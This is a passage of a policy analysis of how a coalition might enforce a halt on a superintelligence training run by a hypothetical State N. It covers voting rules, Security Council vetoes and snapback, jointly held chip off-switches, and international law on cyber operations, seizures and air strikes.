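A simple model shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose that five members judge the evidence independently, and each votes to halt N's project with probability *v*. If N is in breach, *v* is 0.8, and if N is innocent, *v* is 0.2. The chance that exactly *j* members vote to halt is

C(5, *j*) × *v*ʲ × (1 − *v*)⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of five. Adding up the chances for every *j* that meets the requirement gives the table. Its last column is the difference between the other two, or how much more likely N is to be halted if it breaks the limit than if it complies.

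| Votes required | Breaches halted | Innocent projects halted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 points |
| 2 | 99 per cent | 26 per cent | 73 points |
| 3 | 94 per cent | 6 per cent | 88 points |
| 4 | 74 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 73 points |
| 5 | 33 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 33 points |

The difference is the *p* − *q* of the earlier calculation, in which N complies only if (*p* − *q*)*C* > *B*. If the benefit *B* of continuing is 10, majority rule deters N when the punishment *C* is above about 11. If one member can order a halt, or if all five must agree, *C* has to exceed about 31. In this model, unanimity and single-party action give N equally weak reasons to comply. This is because N can expect a breach to go unpunished if all five must agree, and can expect to be punished even for complying if one member can act alone.

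The best rule for the coalition also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *g* be the probability, before the vote, that N is in breach. Let *F* be the harm from missing a breach and *W* the harm from halting an innocent project. Because a guilty N is four times as likely as an innocent one to attract each vote to halt, and a quarter as likely to attract each vote against, *j* votes out of five justify a halt when

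*g* ÷ (1 − *g*) × 4²ʲ⁻⁵ > *W* ÷ *F*

In the previous section, a site that looked suspicious from outside had a 27 per cent chance of being in breach, so *g* = 0.27. Three votes are then enough if a wrongful halt is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a missed breach. Above that, the coalition should require four votes, or all five if a wrongful halt is more than about 24 times as bad. If a missed breach is at least 11 times as bad as a wrongful halt, two votes are enough.

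If N is innocent, delaying a shipment of chips does it little harm, so requiring two votes might be sensible. A missile strike on an innocent N could start a war, and the coalition could probably recover from missing a breach by a facility of N's size. A strike might therefore well require unanimity. Both of MIRI's drafts roughly reverse this by requiring more votes for an inspection than for a strike.

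Article XII is not quite as bad as the table's first row, because a member that suspects N may still hesitate to act alone. Suppose that fear of the later review reduced each member's chance of acting to 0.5 against a guilty N and 0.02 against an innocent one. At least one member would then act in 97 per cent of breaches and 10 per cent of innocent cases, which is nearly as good as a majority vote. The 0.5 and 0.02 are guesses, but the result depends heavily on whether members fear the review.

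### Blocs

This assumes that the members make up their own minds. If three of the five always follow the same leader, that leader decides every majority vote, and the coalition halts 80 per cent of breaches and 20 per cent of innocent projects, just as a single member would. Much the same happens if every member relies on one intelligence report, because a mistake in it misleads them all.

Voting out of loyalty does more damage than copying other members' votes. If two members always protect N, the other three must all vote to halt it, and a majority rule stops only 51 per cent of breaches, down from 94 per cent. If two members always vote against N, only one more vote is needed to halt it, and the share of innocent projects halted rises from 6 to 49 per cent.

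The Security Council's votes on Iran give some idea of how stable such groups can be. In March 2026 it voted on whether to hold a meeting about Iran's nuclear programme, and in September on whether to keep a panel of sanctions experts. Both times eleven members were in favour, China and Russia were against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. An observer could have guessed the second result from the first, although some consistency was to be expected because both votes concerned the same dispute.

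The coalition could require votes from more than one group. Suppose again that three members follow one leader, and that a halt needs their votes and a vote from at least one of the other two members. The coalition would then halt 77 per cent of breaches but only 7 per cent of innocent projects, instead of 20 per cent. N would also find it harder to dismiss the result as the work of its enemies. But somebody has to decide who belongs to which group, and members would probably argue about that as much as about N.

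### Earlier attempts to get round a veto

Governments have looked for ways around vetoes since the Security Council first met. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the UN, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was running. Baruch insisted that no permanent member be able to veto punishment for a violator.

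The Soviet Union objected strongly to that condition. Most members of the Security Council usually sided with the United States, so giving up the veto would have meant accepting the judgement of an American bloc. The Americans would also have kept their bombs during the transition. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

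A proposal to abolish vetoes over AI enforcement would meet the same obstacle. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese officials would probably see a council without vetoes much as Soviet officials saw Baruch's proposal.

The UN General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, found a way to act without abolishing the veto. In the summer of 1950, the Security Council was able to back the defence of South Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting it. After the Soviet delegate returned, the United States and its allies wanted a way around the Soviet veto, and in November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours and, by a two-thirds majority of those voting, recommend what members should do.

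The Assembly can only recommend, whereas the Security Council can give orders. The resolution mentions armed force only for an actual breach of the peace or act of aggression, and N's training run would probably be a threat at most. The results have depended on who backed the vote. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on Israel's invasion of Egypt and then attacked Egypt themselves. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States put financial pressure on them. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 that Russia should leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

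An Assembly vote against N might do more to reassure N than to pressure it. If all 193 members voted, a two-thirds majority would be 129, far more votes than any great power can normally command, so N could hardly blame the result on a single rival. The United States used a smaller body in a similar way in 1962, when the Organization of American States backed its quarantine of Cuba. But persuading 129 governments that a secret training run endangers them could take much longer than the run itself.

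### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto through a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". Under the deal, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. If a participant complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto a resolution imposing new sanctions, but vetoing this one could only help the side that wanted sanctions back.

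Snapback's weak point was that it was unclear who could use it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but still tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's other fourteen members rejected the attempt, and the sanctions were not restored. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered it in August 2025. The Council voted down resolutions that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

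Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran were restored. Russia's delegate argued in March 2026 that the Western countries had lost the right to use snapback by violating the nuclear deal themselves. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia also holds that the underlying resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear question then left the Council's agenda. Britain and its allies say the sanctions bind every UN member.

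China and Russia could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they have obstructed almost everything needed to apply them. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the committee in charge had not met in the year since its revival. The committee has no chair. China and Russia also rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the monitoring panel, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, so the panel will lapse without having had any members.

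The Western governments may now set up their own monitoring team. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) describes a possible team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but its members are Iran's accusers, so everyone else would find it less convincing than a neutral panel.

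The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board has no vetoes, could still act. Arab News reports that the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in twenty years. The referral sent the matter back to the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

It is too early to say whether snapback changed Iran's behaviour, and the evidence may never be clear. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 had already cut inspectors off from Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran has since been at war with the United States.

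A halt agreement could copy the device and correct some of its faults. It could name the officials and inspectors who would run the penalties, so that no later vote was needed to appoint them. It could also settle whether a member that has broken or left the agreement may still complain about others. But no agreement can make China apply sanctions it considers unlawful, and without China the sanctions might have little effect on a state that trades mainly with it.

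Snapback also makes a false accusation hard to undo. One participant's complaint starts the process, as in the first row of the voting table, and an accuser with a veto can block any resolution that would cancel the penalties. A fairer version would let one member start the process and a simple majority stop it. The thirty-day period would also need to be shorter, because in that time N's 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirteen times the proposed limit.

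### Off-switches that members hold jointly

Every rule so far relies on governments to carry out their decisions. A coalition could instead build the decision into the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest this to make leaving the agreement harder, though their draft does not include it. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, new chips could carry a hardware lock that disables them unless several parties keep approving their licences. A third option, which needs no new technology, is to put the data centres in other countries that could seize them.

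In a licensing scheme, each chip would run only until a certain date or for a certain number of operations, and would then need a new licence with the right digital signatures. Cryptographers can split a signing key among five members so that any three can sign together but no two can, and some companies already protect digital money this way. The voting rule would then be built into the licensing system, so a member that lost the vote could not ignore the result.

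The designers would have to specify whether unanimity is needed to switch a chip off or to keep it on. One friend can protect N if all five members must sign to switch it off, but if all five must sign to keep it on, one enemy can stop N, and by the earlier figures 67 per cent of innocent projects would lose their licences. A three-vote rule works the same way in both cases, but wrongful refusals add up when renewals are frequent. If each monthly vote wrongly refuses 6 per cent of innocent facilities, and the votes are independent, about half of them would lose their licence at least once within a year. Members would need to renew licences automatically and vote only when somebody objected.

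The chips are not ready for such methods, though the cryptography is. Scher and colleagues think that a little technological investment could make the methods available, but they concede that today's chips probably could not withstand a determined government, and that owners can decline updates to the chips' built-in software. N's engineers would have the chips in their own building and could spend months looking for a way round the lock. If they found one, it would probably work on every chip of that design.

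N also bought its 10,000 chips before any such scheme existed, so those chips have no off-switch. The off-switches would apply to the coalition's own members first, and to N only when it needed new chips.

The members would have good reason to fear locks that can shut down their chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for sale in China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any, and argued that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Since suspicion alone led to a summons, China is unlikely to accept a lock that it has not helped to design and cannot inspect in the factory. A thief who stole enough keys could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories, and so could any three out of five governments if they fell out with the other two.

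Mutual switches might deter some of this abuse, since a country that shut down its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The deterrent fails if one side has secretly removed its locks. A government that fears a shutdown also has a strong reason to keep a hidden stock of unlocked chips, which the halt is supposed to prevent. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer than the permanent one that Scher and colleagues mention, because the members could correct a mistake the next day.

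### State N goes to the vote

Suppose N has refused inspectors, which by the earlier estimate means a 47 per cent chance that it is in breach. The United States wants to halt the project, but China, N's main trading partner, does not.

| Rule | What action against N requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-member council | Eight votes, or perhaps six if only ten members attend | Sanctions are possible despite China's vote, but China may not apply them |
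| Consensus of the United States and China | Both votes | No joint action |
| Article XII of either draft | One party's own judgement | The United States may act alone at any time |
| Uniting for Peace | Two-thirds of the General Assembly | A recommendation, perhaps after the run has ended |
| Snapback | One complaint and thirty days | Penalties begin, but China may not apply them |
| Joint off-switch | The agreed number of keys | No effect on the chips N already has |

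Under the November draft, China can protect N from every joint measure but not from an American attack. N's leaders would therefore do better to buy air defences and stay close to Beijing than to meet the coalition's demands, because complying would not remove the risk that Washington would misjudge them. The same would be true if China were the accuser and the United States were N's friend.

The fifteen-member council serves N better if enough of its members are open to persuasion. N could ignore the limit if eight members always sided with it, because it would never be punished, or if eight always voted against it, because it would be punished whatever it did. A heavier penalty would not change N's behavior in either case.

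## Cyber operations, seizures and strikes under international law

A coalition can follow its own voting rules and still commit aggression. The vote decides what members may do under their agreement with each other, but their right to use force against State N depends on the United Nations Charter. A forcible halt is lawful if the Security Council authorises it, if it is self-defence, or if N's government consents. Otherwise it is illegal, and if it is serious enough it is also aggression.

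### The ban on force and the Security Council

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against each other. A good purpose does not lift the ban. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission, arguing that it needed the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible for the deaths but also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a raid on N's data centre would not become lawful because it uncovered a forbidden model.

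The ban covers threats as well as attacks. In 1996 the Court advised that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use that force is illegal too. A coalition that announced its willingness to bomb N's data centre might therefore break the Charter by the announcement alone. So might a government that made the harsher threats on which MAIM relies. Threatening to cut off chips does not raise this problem.

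The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It does not have to wait until N harms somebody, or show that N has broken a rule. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could treat a superintelligence project the same way if nine of its fifteen members agreed and no permanent member vetoed the decision.

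When N joined the UN, it promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so it consented in advance to this kind of enforcement even though it never joined the halt. A vote of the coalition's own council has no such authority over N, and on the usual view neither does a General Assembly recommendation.

### Self-defence before an attack

Without Security Council authorisation, an enforcing state would probably have to claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. If a state may build missiles without attacking its neighbours, it is hard to see how training a model could count as attacking them.

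Many governments accept that a state may defend itself just before an attack arrives. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the ship on fire and killed an American. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

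N's training run doesn't come close. With N's few chips, the coalition has years to negotiate, impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council.

A larger project might come closer to justifying force in self-defence. Suppose a state with a million chips had automated its AI research, and its rivals expected superintelligence within weeks. The rivals would have little time left, but they would still have to identify the attack they were defending themselves against. If the state planned to use the AI to disarm them, they could call the project an attack in preparation. If they feared only that the state would lose control of the AI, it is unsettled whether they could claim self-defence.

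Lawyers often distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an imminent attack, from preventive force, used against a danger that may develop later. Few governments accept preventive force as self-defence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the response they expect from rivals "preventive sabotage". The term is probably accurate, but it would not help a government defend the sabotage in court.

If a private company in N runs the project, an enforcing state might borrow an argument from counter-terrorism. Some governments claim a right to use force against an armed group abroad when the local government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023), who considers how the doctrine should deal with AI, suggests dropping the word "unable". That would protect a government that tried to restrain a developer and failed, but not one that refused to try, as N's might. But even with "unable" included,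 the doctrine applies only to a group that has attacked someone or is about to, which is not normally true of an AI company.

### What counts as aggression

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted without a vote in 1974, covers any use of armed force by one state against another that conflicts with the UN Charter. Its examples include bombing another state's territory, blockading its ports and attacking its ships or aircraft. A state can also commit aggression by letting another state use its territory for an attack, so a coalition member that lent an airbase for a strike on N could itself be committing aggression. The term "state" can include a group of states, so acting jointly would not exempt a coalition from the definition.

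Under Article 2 of the definition, using force first in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression. N has not fired at anyone, so if an enforcing state bombed it, there would be prima facie evidence against the enforcing state. The Security Council may still decide not to call the act aggression, for instance because its consequences were too minor.

Article 5 of the definition rules out every political, economic, military or other justification for aggression, but Article 6 leaves the Charter's lawful uses of force untouched. An enforcing state therefore cannot admit to aggression and justify it as preventing human extinction. It can only argue that its strike was lawful self-defence and so was not aggression. The definition doesn't specify which claims of self-defence should succeed.

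Article 5 also denies legal recognition to any "special advantage" that a state gains by aggression. An enforcing state that destroyed N's project and then resumed its own training would have gained such an advantage, even if it said it had acted for safety.

The definition was meant to guide the Security Council, but the United Nations acknowledges in a note on the definition's history that the Council has rarely if ever used it for that. The International Court of Justice has referred to it, and Pezzano's *The War in Ukraine and the Legal Validity of the Definition* examines the many times that governments and UN bodies have invoked it over Russia's invasion. Other governments would probably likewise use it to condemn a strike on N, even if a veto blocked a Council resolution.

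### Pressure without force

States can act in unfriendly ways toward each other without breaking international law. The coalition can normally refuse to sell chips to N or deny visas to its officials, whether or not N has done anything wrong. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that even an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A trade treaty might still entitle N to access to some goods, and the coalition would then need to rely on one of the treaty's exceptions.

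If one state wrongs another, the wronged state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as freezing a government's assets. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The wronged state must first ask the other to stop, except in urgent cases. Its response must not involve force, must be proportionate, must end once the other state complies, and should be reversible as far as possible.

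The coalition would also have to identify an obligation that N had broken, and N cannot have broken an agreement that it never joined. The best candidate is probably the general duty not to let activities on one's territory cause serious harm abroad. An arbitration tribunal applied it in 1941 to a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged American farms. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. Since this is a duty to take care, N could break it before anyone was hurt, for instance by training a very capable model with no safety precautions. No court has applied the duty to AI, and N could point out that American and Chinese companies had already trained much larger models.

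Even if N has broken international law, it is unclear who may respond. The injured state may take countermeasures, but the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether other states may take them on its behalf. In 2019 Estonia's president said states could do so to help the victim of a cyberattack, while France's defence ministry rejected the idea. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although Russia had not invaded them. Supporters of collective countermeasures cite this as a precedent, but those governments gave differing legal explanations for the freeze.

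This dispute matters more for AI than for most wrongs, because a reckless training run injures no particular state before it injures everyone. If only a specially injured state may respond, perhaps no state could lawfully act in time. If any state may respond to the breach of a duty owed to all, N could face countermeasures from 190 governments, each proportionate on its own but possibly excessive in total. The coalition could reduce this danger by agreeing on a limit to its members' combined response.

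A state that pleads necessity does not have to prove that N did wrong. A state may sometimes break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which flew Liberia's flag, ran aground outside British territorial waters and leaked oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested. But the crew had left and the owner had given up the ship, neither of which would be true of N's data centre. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, so it is a better defence for briefly interrupting N's computers than for an air strike.

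In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. That reasoning would help a government that could prove superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent has good reason to worry, but it cannot claim that the disaster is certain.

### Cyber operations, seizures and air strikes

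International law has no separate scale for AI enforcement, so each measure falls under the rules for its physical or digital effects.

| Measure against N | Likely legal character | What could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or rent out computing | Unfriendly but lawful | Nothing more, unless a treaty promises N access |
| Freezing N's state assets | Usually illegal in itself | A prior wrong by N, or a Security Council decision |
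| Cyber operation that briefly interrupts a training run | Disputed, but probably not force | A prior wrong by N, or perhaps necessity |
| Cyber operation that destroys equipment | Probably force | Security Council authorisation, self-defence or N's consent |
| Seizing chips from a foreign ship at sea | Illegal without permission, and possibly force | Permission from the ship's flag state, or Security Council authorisation |
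| Seizing chips inside N with troops | Force, and probably aggression | Security Council authorisation, self-defence or N's consent |
| Air strike on the data centre | Force, and probably aggression | Security Council authorisation, self-defence or N's consent |

Most governments judge cyber operations by comparing their effects with those of ordinary weapons. The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are like those of a physical use of force. The group agreed that Stuxnet met this test because it broke centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack.

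Deleting N's model is harder to classify, because it destroys months of work without breaking any equipment. France has said a cyber operation can count as force even without physical damage, but other governments are more cautious. An operation that isn't force may still be illegal. Britain denies that intruding on a foreign computer automatically violates a rule of sovereignty, while France says it can. The coalition's members could agree on one classification in advance, but N would not have to accept it.

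Whether a measure counts as an armed attack also affects how N may respond. The International Court of Justice treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so N could answer a minor cyber operation with countermeasures but not with missiles. The United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. If N's allies adopted the American view, a fairly limited operation could give them a legal argument for going to war.

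Whether a seizure is lawful depends on where the chips are. Shipments fall under the same port and flag rules that limit the Proliferation Security Initiative. Once the chips are inside N's data centre, the enforcing state would have to send forces into N to seize them. The 1974 definition treats that as aggression, even if the forces stay for only an hour, unless the state has lawful grounds for sending them.

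If the coalition had lawful grounds to bomb the data centre, it would still have to obey the laws of war. It could attack the building only if it was a military target, which would be hard to show for a commercial facility that serves a chatbot. It would also have to call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, parties are to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the laws of war, under which a mission's importance cannot excuse every level of civilian harm.

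### What Article XII can change

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to give protective actions a legal basis. Its first paragraph invokes the right of self-defence and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence could develop quickly. The second paragraph authorises protective actions against both parties and non-parties. In the eighth, parties agree not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

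The eighth paragraph could help discourage retaliation between member states. If the United States disabled a secret data centre in a member state, that state would already have promised not to retaliate, and the other members would have promised not to punish the United States. A government that wanted to avoid a war could cite its promise to its own generals. But the promise covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements, so a state that denied having a secret project would also deny that the promise applied.

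The clause cannot determine whether an action is aggression under general law. Article 103 of the Charter places members' Charter duties above those under any other treaty, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) preserves that priority. If the Security Council found that the enforcing state had committed aggression and ordered sanctions, the parties would have to apply them despite the clause. The United States and China could veto such a finding against themselves, but other members that carried out protective actions would not have that power.

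Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ban on aggression is a standard example. Article 44(5) bars states from saving the rest of such a treaty by removing the offending clause. So if a court read Article XII as permitting aggression, the limits on training, the inspections and the chip controls could all be void too.

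A court would probably try to read the clause more charitably, as covering only force that is already lawful. The drafters could ensure this reading by adding that nothing in Article XII permits force that the Charter forbids. That would protect the rest of the agreement but remove most of the permission Article XII seems to give. The earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes with an admission that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise it.

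The promise not to retaliate could also conflict with existing alliances. China and North Korea have had a mutual defence treaty since 1961. If the United States struck a North Korean data centre under Article XII, China would have promised the United States not to retaliate, but it would also have promised to help North Korea. North Korea would not have signed the new agreement, so the 1961 treaty would still govern China's obligations to it. China would have to break one of these promises unless it renegotiated the alliance first.

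### Consenting to force in advance

If a state consents to foreign troops operating on its territory, their presence is not a use of force against it. It is much less clear whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that it may oppose when it happens.

Some treaties come close to Article XII. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But the members' leaders must decide on it together, whereas Article XII lets any single party decide.

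Cyprus shows what can happen when a single state decides whether to act. In 1960 it agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore its constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. After a Greek-backed coup in 1974, Turkey invoked this right and invaded. Cyprus denies that the treaty permitted force at all. The treaty limited any action to restoring the order it had created, but Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. Article XII similarly limits protective actions to preventing superintelligence and forbids permanent occupation. Those limits would help a victim argue that an enforcing state had gone too far, but they might not make that state withdraw its troops.

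Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can withdraw consent it gave in a treaty. On one view, consent must exist when the force is used, so a member could make a strike illegal by objecting beforehand. This fits a 2005 case in which the International Court of Justice found that Congo could end its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any formalities. It also fits the 1974 definition of aggression, which includes keeping troops in a country after the agreement allowing them has ended. On the other view, a state that consents in a treaty can withdraw only by the treaty's own procedure, which under MIRI's draft takes twelve months. The 2005 case doesn't settle the matter, because Congo had given its consent much less formally than by treaty.

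A safer agreement would ask members to consent to less. A member could agree that inspectors may disconnect its chips, or that the chips stop working if their licence expires. A later government might resent this, but switching off a chip with its owner's prior agreement is much easier to defend than bombing the building that houses it. The members could leave the use of force to the Security Council or to ordinary self-defence.

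### States that never joined, and states that leave

N has given no consent of either kind. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. Article XII authorises action against non-parties whose activities violate other articles of the draft, but N cannot violate articles that do not bind it. The agreement may show that Washington's partners approve of an American air mission, but it gives the United States no right against N.

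The training limit could become customary law binding on N if states generally followed it and treated it as law. N could probably still exempt itself by objecting from the start. If it didn't object and later broke the limit, it would be violating international law, and the coalition could respond with countermeasures but would still have no general right to use force.

Threatening N with illegal force until it signed would not help either, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by an illegal threat or use of force. Economic pressure does not void a treaty. Some governments wanted the convention to cover it too, but settled for a separate declaration condemning it. So if N signed to end a chip embargo, its signature would normally be valid.

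Although the agreement cannot impose duties on N, it can give N rights. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty may grant a right to a state that is not a party to it, and that state is presumed to accept unless it indicates otherwise. The coalition could promise every non-party not to use force against training runs below a stated limit, and could bind itself not to revoke the promise without that state's consent. N would then have a legal claim to the assurance without joining the agreement. MIRI's draft contains no such promise.

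The coalition has a stronger legal position against a state that joins and then leaves than against N, because that state accepted the agreement's terms when it joined. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during the twelve months' notice. Under Article XV, it also remains subject to protective actions after it leaves if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. If it left without giving up its chips, it would have broken a promise while still a member, and the other members could respond with countermeasures even after it had gone.

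That would not justify bombing it. Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the sanctions rested on the Council's own powers, which apply to every UN member, and the resolution did not authorise force. It is a good precedent for asking the Council to act against a state that has left a treaty, but it does not show that the remaining members may attack that state by themselves.

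The clause could also make states less willing to join. Under the draft, the coalition may attack a state whether it joins, leaves or stays out, but only a state that joins promises not to call the attack aggression. A cautious legal adviser in N might therefore recommend that N observe the training limit without signing, since N would be about as safe and would keep all of its legal rights.

### Whether the threat of extinction should widen the right

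Some of the legal difficulty arises because the rules were not written for this danger. Webster's test suits attacks that a state can recognise before they arrive, and the Charter's wording suits attacks that the victim usually survives and can then respond to. The threat from superintelligence may fit neither description. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that superintelligence could arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. If so, the last chance to stop it might come while the project still looked like ordinary software development. A government that had to wait for an armed attack would then be unable to use its right of self-defence.

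In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. In *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, Dill (2023) asks whether the law restricts defensive force in such emergencies at all, and whether it should. Supporters of a wider right to use force can argue that if the law might allow a nuclear weapon to be used to save one country, it should allow a conventional strike on one building to save every country.

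The numbers seem to support them. The world has more than 8 billion people, so a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would cause over 8 million deaths in expectation. A strike that killed 100 people and had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war with 100 million deaths would cause about 1 million. Lawmakers could also keep the right narrow by requiring a finding by independent engineers, a failed appeal to the Security Council, and proof that the enforcing state had stopped its own comparable work. N's facility would not qualify because it is too small.

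But the comparison depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and the government that wants to attack would supply it. If the true chance were one in a million, the project would cause about 8,000 deaths in expectation, and the strike would be far worse than the danger. No court could easily check the figure. Senaratne and Mahingoda, using Israel and Iran as their example, argue that governments have already stretched anticipatory self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force. A right based on extinction risk would be easier to stretch, because the predicted harm is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify war.

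Every state would have the new right, not only careful ones. Suppose thirty states could strike a foreign data centre, and each had a 2 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that it must. If they judged independently, at least one would make that mistake in about 45 per cent of years. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work. Russia could cite the new right against American laboratories, which are much closer to superintelligence than N is. An American government that wanted the right against N would be unlikely to accept Russia's use of it.

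N could use the same argument against the coalition. If the coalition's aircraft were preparing to bomb its data centre, N would face a more immediate attack than anything the coalition feared from N, and could claim a right to destroy the aircraft first. A rule that let both sides strike first would make the security dilemma worse. Carayannis and Draper argue that superintelligence would be especially dangerous if it emerged in a world where states still treated war as normal, and a new legal ground for war would help keep it normal.

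The strongest cases for force might not need a new legal right. A government that was certain of extinction would probably act whatever the law said, and the 1974 definition of aggression lets the Security Council consider the circumstances before calling an act aggression. In the Albanian case, the International Court of Justice found that Britain had broken the law but ordered nothing further against it. Keeping force illegal would therefore leave room for leniency afterwards, and would give a government that was only fairly worried a better reason to wait. But the enforcing state might hold a veto in the Security Council, so N could not count on anyone to judge the act.

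## How the halted state and third parties read the action

If a state took enforcement action against State N, N's generals would have hours at most to decide whether it was the start of a war, and other governments would take sides within days. A court might take years to decide whether the action was lawful. The generals and the other governments would want to know whether the enforcing state wants anything besides a halt to the AI project, whether its evidence is sound, and whether the pressure will end if N complies.

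### Who is watching

N's government cares most about whether compliance ends the pressure. It also knows whether the training run exists, which outsiders can only estimate. If there is no run, N's leaders will think that the coalition has either made a mistake or invented a pretext, and the more highly they rate the coalition's spies, the less likely they are to believe it was a mistake. So if N is innocent, a very confident accusation could look like proof of bad faith. N could more easily believe the coalition had made an honest mistake if the coalition admitted how unsure it was.

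N's armed forces see the action before anyone explains it. If a cyber operation cuts the power to the data centre and also blacks out a nearby radar station, the officer on duty has to consider that disabling the radar was the purpose. An enforcing state that wants N to see the action as limited should therefore leave N's radar and military communications alone, even if disabling them would make the operation safer for its own side.

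Most of N's public has probably never heard of a limit on training. People would learn that foreigners had shut down a building in their country, and their anger could stop the government from giving way even if it wanted to. A president who would unplug the chips after a private letter might refuse the same demand if it were made on television. But a promise that nobody else has heard is easier to break. The coalition could send its demand privately and tell N that it will publish the full text a week later.

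N's allies must decide whether their promise to defend N applies, and they will wonder whether their own data centres are next. An ally that learns of the action from the news will probably assume the worst. Uncommitted states have less to fear, but they can sell N chips, open or close their airspace, and vote at the United Nations. They will mostly ask what rule the coalition is applying and whether it could one day apply to them.

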